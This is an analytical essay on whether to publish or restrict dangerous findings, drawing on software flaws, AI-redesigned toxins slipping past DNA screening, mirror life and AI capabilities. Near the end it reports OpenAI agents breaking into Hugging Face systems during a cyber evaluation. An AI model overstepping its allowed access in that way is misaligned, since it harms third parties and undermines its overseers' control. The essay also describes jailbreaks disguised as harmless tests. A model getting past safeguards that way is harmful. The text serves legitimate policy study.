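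How much publication helps defenders depends largely on how many more people will then work on a solution. Shapiro and Siegel describe a case in which the US government had put performance data for fingerprint readers on a public website. Two academics, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, used the data to show that terrorists could get past the fingerprint checks at the border. They also found a fix that worked even if the terrorists knew exactly how the system operated. The programme's managers had never considered the weakness, so they had never sent the data to anyone with the right expertise. If the government had shared the data only with people it chose, Wein and Baveja would probably not have received it.

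But that problem had a solution, and extra researchers can't help much when a problem has none. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is part of how the system works. They also ask whether defenders could detect an attack, and whether it would overwhelm them even if they did. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example. If scientists had published everything about uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but the centrifuge designs wouldn't have helped them build better bunkers.

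Whether publishing information about a disease helps defenders more than attackers seems to depend on the pathogen. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has no vaccine. Shapiro and Siegel, however, use disease genomes as an example of information that would obviously interest terrorists but could help companies develop vaccines faster.

Even a good solution helps only if it reaches people. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but a defence spreads slowly when millions of people have to buy something or change their habits. Powered respirators already exist, for example, but they cost too much to be a general solution.

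Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe write that vendors can often make a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that many computers install it automatically. They consider this a reasonable argument for telling the public once the vendor has had time to prepare. Their description was somewhat optimistic even in 2020, since fixes reach many phones and large companies slowly, but software flaws are still much easier to defend against than most pathogens.

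### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding whether to publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

This is good advice when the other groups reason in the same way. Suppose five laboratories reach the same dangerous result in the same year. Each expects the others to publish, decides that silence is pointless, and submits a paper. Their predictions come true only because they all acted on them. If each had asked what all five should do, the result might have stayed private.

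The advice works less well when a rival won't follow the field's norms. Shevlane and Dafoe count the chance that attackers will discover something on their own, presumably because attackers don't care what researchers have agreed. The same reasoning could apply to a researcher who rejects the agreement or has already sent a paper to the printer. Once other people had published the Linux flaws that Hyunwoo Kim was holding under embargo, keeping his own report private would have protected nobody.

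Correctly predicting that a result will come out anyway does not settle whether to publish it now. If it will come out in six months whatever the finder does, publishing today gives both attackers and defenders six extra months. The decision matters less than if the result might stay secret, but the finder still has to work out which side would use the time better.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what others have published. They seem to disagree with Lewis and colleagues, who treat how much a finding adds as a sign of how hazardous it is. Ten papers might each remove a tenth of the difficulty of making a weapon, and every author could honestly call their contribution small. So someone has to look at the whole line of research, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. But I don't see what anyone would gain by restricting a paper that only repeats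 a textbook, since it gives attackers nothing new.

### A worked example

The following calculation is a simplified illustration. It doesn't come from Swire or from Shevlane and Dafoe, and the numbers are guesses chosen to show how the factors interact. It uses three quantities:

- r is the chance that an attacker finds and uses the flaw without help.
- u is the chance that publication enables an attack that would not otherwise occur.
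- f is the share of the loss that the resulting defences avert.

If the finder stays silent, the chance of an attack is r. If the finder publishes, it rises to r + (1 − r)u, because publication can only add an attack in the cases where there wouldn't have been one already. The defences then reduce the loss, leaving a share of 1 − f. Publication lowers the expected loss when:

(r + (1 − r)u)(1 − f) < r

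The size of the possible loss multiplies both sides and cancels, so the results below are shares of the loss a successful attack would cause.

| Case | r | u | f | Expected loss if silent | Expected loss if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable bug, published | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Pathogen without a countermeasure, published | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.054 |
| The same pathogen, shared privately | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

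Publishing the bug raises the chance of an attack from 40% to 70%, but the patch prevents most of the damage, so the expected loss falls by more than four-fifths. Publishing the pathogen finding makes the expected loss more than five times as large, even though publication is only a tenth as likely to lead to an attack as it was for the bug. Attackers were unlikely to find the pathogen unaided, and defenders can't do much with the warning.

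In Shapiro and Siegel's similar model of terrorism, releasing information about a target makes terrorists more likely to know about it but also makes it easier to defend. They find that a government should release the information once the chance that terrorists already know passes a threshold, which is lower when the release helps the defence more. In the example here, publication helps only if r is greater than u(1 − f) / (f + u(1 − f)), which is about 5% for the bug and about 31% for the pathogen. The two 90-day rediscovery rates for software, under 1% and about 20%, fall on either side of the bug's threshold, so a finder could reasonably decide either way, depending on the software.

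Private sharing, which is meant to avoid the choice between publication and silence, lowers the expected loss in the table by only about 1% compared with silence, even though it reduces u from 5% to 0.1%. The benefit is small because the chosen defenders can avert only a tenth of the loss. Without a leak, telling them would reduce the expected loss from 0.01 to 0.009, but the small chance of a leak cancels almost nine-tenths of that reduction. If they could avert only 5% of the loss, telling them would be slightly worse than telling nobody.

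If defenders could instead avert half the loss, perhaps because a drug company already has a promising treatment, private sharing would reduce the expected loss to about 0.0055, while publication would still raise it to about 0.03. With these values of r and u, private sharing is better than silence when defenders can avert more than about 9% of the loss, and publication is better than silence only when they can avert more than about 83%. When the share they can avert is between those figures, the finder has a good reason to use tiered access. This assumes that a selected group could do as much as the whole public, which wasn't true of the fingerprint readers.

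According to Shapiro and Siegel, telling a selected group is likely to be enough when officials know which experts they need and what to tell them. This is easier when the finding concerns one known target, because officials can go straight to its owner. But the owner may not want to pay for protection. When the US nuclear regulator revised which attacks power plants must be able to resist, it left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much. Shapiro and Siegel think public exposure can force companies to spend more in such cases, much as a disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor.

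### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is probably timing. It treats the defences as ready when the attack comes, but a bug published today may have no patch for weeks. Suppose half the loss happens before users install the fix. The defences then avert 45% of the loss instead of 90%, and publication leaves an expected loss of 0.385, only slightly below the 0.4 expected without publication.

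Reporting to the vendor first avoids most of this problem. If a private report has a 1% chance of leading to an attack and the vendor's patch averts 90% of the loss, the expected loss is about 0.04. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. But if the vendor ignores the report, the expected loss is about 0.41, slightly higher than if the finder had said nothing, so the finder needs to give the vendor a deadline.

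Time also changes r. A 1% chance each year that attackers discover something becomes nearly 10% over a decade. If defenders could develop a countermeasure in that decade, it might be worth telling some of them now, even if they can do little this year.

The formula considers one flaw at a time, so it leaves out lessons that apply to other flaws. A good write-up can teach some developers to avoid the same mistake, but it can also show attackers where to look next. The formula also leaves out how defending one target affects others. Shapiro and Siegel note that terrorists who find one target well protected may choose another, so some of the loss counted as averted in f may only have moved to a different target.

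Shevlane and Dafoe say their framework should be only one input to a decision because it leaves out the benefits of openness besides security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control of research. Once a finder includes these benefits, the size of the possible loss matters again. Publishing the pathogen finding in the example raises the expected loss by about 4.4% of the loss an attack would cause. If an attack would do $1 million of damage, the increase is about $44,000, and the scientific value of a paper could easily be greater. If an attack would kill a million people, the increase is about 44,000 expected deaths.

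The formula also assumes that whoever decides wants to minimise everyone's losses. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article by Swire on people's actual incentives. A company may hide a flaw because disclosure would help its competitors, or publish a design because openness attracts customers, and neither reason has much to do with security. Officials have a reason to keep information about a target secret, because they can expect blame if they release it and someone then attacks the target, even if the release was the right decision.

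One commenter on *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a forum post about Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, worried that frameworks like the paper's encourage people to check boxes and pass on responsibility instead of thinking about a new threat. Another reader replied that this framework seemed more like a way to organise one's thoughts, and that even box-checking could be an improvement where people would otherwise give the risk almost no thought.

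A formula with numbers probably carries more of this danger, because the numbers look more certain than they are. In the private-sharing case, a finder who estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak leading to an attack would tell the defenders, while one who estimated 1 in 500 would not. Nobody can estimate this risk precisely enough to say which finder is right.

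## Computer flaws without a patch and biological findings with one

According to Kaufman, the two cultures differ because computer flaws get patches and biological ones usually don't. If that's right, a computer researcher who finds a flaw nobody can patch should behave like a biologist, and a biologist whose finding has a quick fix should behave like a computer researcher. Both situations have come up. In four well-known computing cases, the researchers mostly waited longer than usual but eventually published nearly everything.

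### Locks, fare cards and car keys

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, began applying the methods of code-breaking to mechanical locks. Many offices and student residences use master keying, in which each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens the whole building. Blaze found that someone with one ordinary key and access to the lock it fitted could work out the master key. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned that this took little skill and left no evidence, and that no simple measure would fully prevent it except giving up master keying.

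He had finished the research the previous autumn and quietly sent the details to the lock industry, the police and security specialists. By January there was some evidence that the details were circulating in the underground too. He decided that secrecy was no longer possible and that a public warning would do more good than harm. Even then, his notice mentioned a video demonstration that only qualified security professionals could obtain.

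Most of the angry letters from locksmiths, according to Blaze (2003) in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. Blaze thought these complaints contradicted each other. Both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths, but that would reflect worse on the trade, because people had told him that the industry had known about the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, puts the figure at over a century, and mentions a thief who made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth A$1.5 million.

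The evidence about what the industry knew is second-hand, though the letters support it. If it's true, locksmiths treated an unpatchable flaw much as cautious people in biosecurity would, with bad results. Lock designs that resist the attack already existed, but they sold poorly because buyers had no reason to want them. Nobody can patch a lock that is already installed, but owners of new buildings could have bought the resistant designs, and over fifty years many doors would have had them.

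In March 2008 Bart Jacobs and his colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands broke the security of the MIFARE Classic, a chip used around the world in building passes and fare cards, including London's Oyster card. Transport operators couldn't update the cards in people's wallets, so a real fix meant issuing new cards and often installing new readers. The researchers told the Dutch government and the chip's maker, NXP, and planned to publish in October.

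NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication of the paper. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the company argued that the paper would let criminals break into security systems and travel fraudulently, and would harm NXP and its users worldwide. The judge refused on 18 July. Radboud University (2008) welcomed the ruling, which treated the paper as protected expression and stressed the importance of publishing research in a democratic society. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reports that the judge weighed this against NXP's commercial interests. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the judge as saying that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip rather than from the article.

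That is a good answer to a company complaining about its own losses, but a weaker one for other people. If a thief learned from the paper how to copy an office pass, both the publication and the chip would have harmed the office. Fred Rausch, a director at NXP, complained that the paper would come out before the company had time to take extra security measures, according to Dutch News' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). Seven months is a generous amount of time to fix software, but replacing a whole city's cards can take years.

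Volkswagen had more success in court than NXP. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud, Roel Verdult and Barış Ege, had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that a car's immobiliser uses to check that the right key is present. They warned the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the work at a conference. In June 2013 the High Court in London granted Volkswagen an interim injunction against publishing the chip's secret algorithm. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from key-programming software that anyone could buy online, and the judge thought the people behind that software had probably obtained it improperly. He accepted that academic free speech was valuable, but weighed it against the security of millions of cars. The researchers could still have published the paper without the algorithm, but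 they chose not to.

The paper appeared in August 2015, after negotiations, with one sentence removed. This was 33 months after the first warning, and cars already on the road still had no simple remedy, because their owners would have needed new keys and often new parts. It isn't clear that the delay protected many owners, because the software had been on sale since 2009 and anyone able to extract the algorithm from it didn't need the paper.

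The Dutch and English judges weighed similar dangers but reached opposite results, partly, it seems, because of where the information came from. The MIFARE researchers had worked out the chip's design themselves, while the Megamos researchers had relied on a secret that appeared to have been stolen from someone else. The source of the information is of little help to a finder judging whether publication is safe.

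### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told the processor makers Intel, AMD and Arm about a family of flaws in their designs. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but the work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to infer data it shouldn't be able to read. Several other teams found the same flaws independently within months, although the designs were years old.

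Operating system makers could block one of the flaws, Meltdown, with some loss of speed. Spectre was much harder to block because it came from a feature that nearly every fast processor shared. Software changes could make particular attacks more difficult, but a thorough fix needed new chips. CERT/CC at first publicly advised replacing the processor, but soon withdrew that advice as impractical.

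Project Zero set aside its 90-day deadline, and everyone involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed programmers making odd, urgent changes to Linux and guessed the reason, so the finders and vendors went public on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report. The papers explained the attacks fully, and the one on Spectre included example code.

The long embargo worked well for the companies inside it, but smaller cloud providers and some operating system projects learned of the flaws from the news and had to start from nothing. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government's computer emergency team beforehand either. A seven-month embargo has a chance of holding only if few people are told, and those left out had no time to prepare before the flaws became public.

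| Flaw | First private warning | Publication | What the published paper left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks | Autumn 2002 | January 2003 | Nothing essential |
| MIFARE Classic | March 2008 | October 2008 | The court required no cuts |
| Megamos Crypto | November 2012 | August 2015 | One sentence |
| Spectre and Meltdown | June 2017 | January 2018 | Very little |

So these researchers treated the lack of a patch as a reason to wait, and only Volkswagen's injunction made the wait longer than about seven months. The sample is biased, because the table can't include researchers who found an unpatchable flaw and never mentioned it.

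They could justify publishing partly because people had other ways to protect themselves. A building manager who read Blaze's notice could stop using master keys, and a transport operator could watch for copied cards while it ordered new ones. In the formula for expected loss, f was well above zero even without a patch. Attackers also seemed likely to find the flaws without help, or had already found them.

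The stakes were also lower with a cloned fare card than with a pandemic, so these cases don't show what computer researchers would do with an unpatchable flaw that might kill a million people. A weaker form of Kaufman's argument still holds, in which the case for disclosure depends on whether the people who hear about a flaw can do anything useful about it. A patch is the most convenient response, but others can be useful too.

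### How companies screen DNA orders

Someone who wants to test a protein designed on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a DNA synthesis company. A fairly small number of identifiable businesses can therefore stop a dangerous design before it physically exists, a kind of control that biosecurity mostly lacks elsewhere.

The companies check both the customer and the sequence. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, screening software compares the order with known sequences of concern and flags it if its best match is one of them. This sometimes flags a harmless gene from a regulated organism. More seriously, it can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely resemble any on the list.

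Most of this screening has been voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without vetting the buyer properly. Companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which set common standards, partly so that a customer turned away by one member couldn't go to another. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Under a framework issued in 2024, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a stricter replacement in May 2025, which was still pending in March 2026.

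Britain has guidance but no means of enforcing it. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect the EU to adopt it before 2027. In the US, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require private companies to screen regardless of who the customer is. The industry broadly supports such rules, perhaps out of public spirit, though large companies already pay for screening and would probably like their cheaper competitors to pay for it too.

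### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. They generated thousands of altered versions of ricin on a computer and asked DNA companies to screen them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, dates their internal report to 27 October.

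Almost all the variants passed screening. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, said in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* that 10,000 variants passed "like a hot knife through butter". At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, held up the report and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute it.

Horvitz took the advice. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the result the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity, and the team also borrowed the rest of the procedure from computing. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz describes setting up something like a computer emergency response team with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists. According to Wittmann, the main screening systems had a first patch within a week or two.

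That patch might have caught only redesigned ricin, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, mostly ones already subject to export controls or similar restrictions, and ten viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 variants. The work stayed confidential for ten months. Around July 2024 the team told the members of the IGSC, more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software.

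That December, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released a public preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. They reported that the patched tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants that were more likely to work, and that not every tool had been unreliable before the patches. Their peer-reviewed version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came out in *Science* on 2 October 2025, a little over 23 months after the internal report.

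On average, about 3% of the likelier variants therefore still got through, and a weak tool may have missed more. A miss matters somewhat less in DNA screening than in software, where an attacker can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. A DNA company can notice when a customer's orders keep getting flagged, and ask who they are and what they want the DNA for.

The team judged which variants were "likelier to work" by having a computer predict each one's shape and compare it with the original protein's, since shape largely determines what a protein does. Nobody made the variants. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University who wasn't involved, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study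 on strengthening biosecurity screening* that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that some of the designs might be impractical to make.

Some of the same researchers found a legal way to check. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins and tested them in a laboratory. Redesigned proteins with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that current tools couldn't reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening and still work. This suggests the original flaw is less dangerous than the headlines implied, but it is still real, because an attacker might not need a reliable method.

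Unlike in the case of botulinum toxin H, members of the original team helped run the test that made their own finding less alarming.

The patches have held up fairly well since. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on a harder task, recognising redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Two did it well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. But all of these tools still depend on some resemblance to a known sequence. If AI tools learn to design working proteins with almost no such resemblance, companies will need software that predicts what a protein does, and nobody has that ready to use. Computer security has the same problem with whole classes of flaw, where each patch helps only until someone finds the next variation.

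It is unclear how many attackers the patches stopped. James Diggans, the head of biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and chair of the IGSC's board, told WBHM that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to misuse the technology may be close to zero. That is somewhat reassuring, and very different from computing, where attacks are constant. But Twist can only count orders that looked suspicious, so its figure would miss the kind of order that the flaw let through.

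The biologists therefore followed the timing of coordinated disclosure once a fix was possible. This is an imperfect test, because the flaw they patched was in software. The patch made the companies better at detecting disguised orders for ricin, but ricin itself is as poisonous as before.

### Who may see the data

People who find computer flaws normally publish the technical details after the patch. The Paraphrase team didn't, and spent far longer on this decision than on the flaw. Wittmann says the first paper took a month and the larger study about two months, and the team then needed between a year and a half and two years to work out what to publish and how.

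The officials and specialists they consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything made public so that people could build better defences. Others thought nobody should ever share such information, given how bad the consequences could be. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. That is a reasonable objection to most papers, but Horvitz pointed out that the vagueness was meant to stop the wrong people from reproducing the work.

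The compromise was tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Everyone can read the paper. To sort the rest of the material, the team asked how much each item would help a malicious person who could already use the public tools, says Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and then IBBIS's technical lead. They settled on three restricted tiers. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds which of them the screening tools caught, and the third, the most sensitive, contains the software.

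Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the system works. To request access, researchers give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to what they will receive and includes a promise not to share it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely. The rules also allow for declassification when the risk falls, and specify what kind of organisation should take over if IBBIS closes.

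These last provisions matter because secrets often outlive the reasons for keeping them. If design tools improve enough that anyone could produce the same sequences in an afternoon, restricting access to the original data will protect nobody. A disclosure deadline avoids this problem by automatically ending the secrecy on a set date. Under IBBIS's rules, somebody has to review the data again and decide to release it, and a committee that will take the blame for releasing it too early has little reason to hurry.

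Alexanian says IBBIS tried to start from what should disqualify an applicant, and that most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible reason should get access. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. This is better than the treatment Thorstad got, and it gives outsiders like the two academics in the fingerprint case a way to get the data, though they would still have to know that it might be useful before applying.

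Tiered access also let the team publish more. The *Science* paper included much that the December 2024 preprint had left out, because the team could restrict access to the items that really worried them. Alexanian found that readers thought the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data. Another team, which had used a drug-design model to propose thousands of likely nerve agents, published a warning but withheld the structures, so other scientists had less to check.

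Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement. It may be hard to copy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, includes six case studies, one of which is about an unnamed small international body with a collection of redesigned sequences and screening results much like the Paraphrase data. The body had already spent a lot of staff time on tiered access. It expected to spend more on checking every applicant, and to pay legal fees for the agreements and for advice on export controls. It wanted guidance on how to match restrictions to the level of risk, but there was hardly any.

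Large institutions find it easier to vet users and host sensitive software. Two American national laboratories told NTI that neither was very difficult. But a scientist in Brazil or China may not want to depend on an American government laboratory's approval. Several of the organisations also had to negotiate with journals, since many publishers and funders require authors to make all their data public.

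Most academic teams have no funder like Microsoft to pay for an endowment, so they would need an existing organisation to take their data. IBBIS was already talking to other groups about this in late 2025, and it holds the restricted data from the 2026 paper. Publishing quickly enough may be harder. Diggans would like someone to repeat the whole study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper appeared. If each round took 18 months to publish, the public would always be about three rounds behind.

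### Screening against a secret list

Screening software needs a list of what to look for, and that list is an information hazard. Suppose researchers discover a virus that would probably cause a pandemic if it got out. Nearly everyone would want DNA companies to refuse orders for it. But if the companies use a public list and the virus is added, anyone who reads it can learn that the virus is dangerous, and any notes explaining why increase the hazard.

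In 2019 Diggans and Emily Leproust, Twist's chief executive, called for a shared database of dangerous sequences with an account of how each one causes harm. Some readers took this as a call to publish the database, and the paper does use the words "publicly available". But they also wrote that the database should be open to DNA companies at home and abroad, or that companies should at least be able to use a screening service that draws on it. Sharing it with a few hundred companies would expose it to far fewer people than posting it on the internet, but many people would still have to keep it secret.

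IBBIS accepts the openness. Its free screening software, the Common Mechanism, relies largely on public sequence data, and anyone can read the code and point out mistakes. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit that Esvelt helped found, instead designed a system that lets companies screen orders without seeing the list.

SecureDNA's method also protects the customer, whose order may be a trade secret. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers, each holding one part of a secret key. Each server applies its part of the key and sends back the results, and the disguise keeps the sequences hidden from the servers. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a code for each piece that depends on its sequence and on the whole key. It sends these codes to a database that contains only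 the codes of hazardous sequences, made with the same key, and the database returns whether there is a match.

This resembles the hashmarks proposal, except that attackers can't check guesses on their own computer. Each guess has to go through the key servers, which can detect a suspicious number of requests and block them. An attacker would have to compromise several servers to get the whole key.

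Keeping the list secret also prevents outsiders from inspecting it. A company can't see whether the curators have left out something important or included something harmless, and a researcher whose order is refused may have trouble contesting the decision. Because people have to trust the curators, independent reviewers would need access to the list from time to time. The secrecy is also incomplete, since a customer whose order is refused learns that the sequence is on the list.

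Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA, strengthen the argument for a hidden list. If the manufacturer stored the list on every machine, somebody would eventually extract it. If the machine sent each order to an outside service, many customers wouldn't want their designs to leave the building. Sending only disguised pieces of each order avoids both problems, as long as the machine is connected and nobody tampers with it.

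No screening system will prevent a government from taking the machine apart or building its own. The more realistic aim is to stop a single person with access to an ordinary laboratory. If that person has to dismantle an expensive machine first, a colleague may well ask what they are doing.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned in *Science* of a biological danger for which nobody had a fix. *Confronting risks of mirror life* argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Life's large molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to fight it off. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check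 might also leave it alone. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the paper. They considered possible countermeasures and doubted that any could contain a mirror bacterium once it had spread through the environment.

Under the rule that people should stay quiet about threats with no fix, this should have remained private. The authors disagreed, partly because they judged that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take large teams and a lot of money, so no terrorist could act on the paper soon. The idea was also hardly secret, since scientists had speculated about mirror organisms for decades. And some respectable laboratories were already trying to make them, including that of Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, who gave up the work as she came to understand the risk.

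Readers could also act on the warning, by not building it. The warning had to reach chemists, biologists and funders in many countries, including some who hadn't yet thought of starting, and a private one would have missed most of them. The "defenders" were largely the same people who might cause the disaster, and most of them meant no harm. A paper on how to make a known virus worse is very different, because well-meaning readers have nothing to stop doing and the warning mostly helps people who do mean harm.

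Some scientists thought the alarm was premature. A living mirror cell may be several decades away or may never be possible, and nobody can test how an immune system would respond to something that doesn't exist. Others worried about the effect on useful research. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and making one is very different from making an organism. The scientists who raised the alarm had tried to address this concern by saying that work on such molecules should continue, but some of the machinery for producing large mirror molecules would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image enzymes, is among those who think the research should continue because a mirror organism is so remote.

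A more awkward objection, from biosecurity itself, is that warnings can give attackers ideas, as they did al-Qaeda. A 300-page report on a possible threat to most complex life could easily do the same. This matters little while nobody can build what the report describes. If the work becomes cheap in 2045, the report will still be available, and whether publishing it was wise will depend on what governments and scientists did in the meantime.

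They have done something already. Less than two years after the warning, the US government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 funding ban.

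## Which model fits a dangerous AI capability

The scientists who warned about mirror life could ask their readers not to build it. People usually find a dangerous capability in an AI system after the system has been built, so they need to know who can still do something about it. The developer of a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's computers, can change every copy at once, but nobody can do that with an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download.

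### Four kinds of finding

A safeguard flaw in a hosted model is the closest thing in AI to an ordinary software bug. The usual example is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers when its developer meant it to refuse. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from several companies' models. The hackers apparently got past some safeguards by making their requests look like part of a harmless test. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, add a filter or close the attackers' accounts, and its customers don't have to install anything.

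The repair is less complete than a software patch, because the model can still do whatever the filter blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch those.

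A dangerous capability in a hosted or unreleased model is harder to deal with. The developer can immediately delay the release or limit who uses the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly restricted such capabilities instead of trying to remove them, because defenders want the same skills. The restriction works until another developer's model has the same capability.

An unreleased model can do damage while its developer is testing it. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this respect, the test was more like making a virus contagious in a laboratory than reproducing a software bug. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards to improve isolation and monitoring.

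If the capability is in released open weights, the original developer can do very little. A website can delete the file, but other people will have copies and can remove the safeguards. Defense is then left to those who protect whatever the model might be used against, such as software vendors or DNA synthesis companies. Anyone who downloads the model can discover the same capability, so keeping it secret usually protects little, though secrecy helps more if bringing out the capability took months of skilled work.

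The remaining kind of finding is a research method that would make many models more dangerous, such as a cheap way to strip safeguards from any open model. No single developer can fix this. Developers might make future models resistant to the method, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded. In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the parts of an AI publication help different people. An original idea mostly helps skilled people who couldn't quite have thought of it themselves, code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. So if the idea was the difficult part, publishing a dangerous method without the code withholds little.

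The times in this table are rough judgements, apart from the four-month estimate, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Finding | Who can act | How fast | Can anyone contain it? | How soon others may reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flaw in a hosted model | The developer | Hours to weeks | Yes, though similar tricks may still work | Days or weeks, since any user can try |
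| Dangerous capability in a hosted or unreleased model | The developer, then whoever protects the likely targets | Immediately for access, longer for the targets | Yes, until other models catch up | About four months for open-weight models |
| Dangerous capability in released open weights | Only those who protect the likely targets | As fast as the targets can change | No | Someone may have done so already |
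| Method that makes many models more dangerous | Developers of future models, and those who protect the targets | Months or longer | Only before it spreads | Weeks to years, depending on how original it is |

### The restricted releases of Mythos Preview and Astra

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level before long, perhaps including some less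 committed to safety.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic handled the flaws and the capability differently. It followed coordinated disclosure for the flaws, publishing technical details of some that vendors had already patched. For many others, it published only a hash of the details and promised to release the details themselves after a fix. It described the capability at length but withheld the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, ran to 244 pages, and that Anthropic had never before published one for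 a model it wasn't selling.

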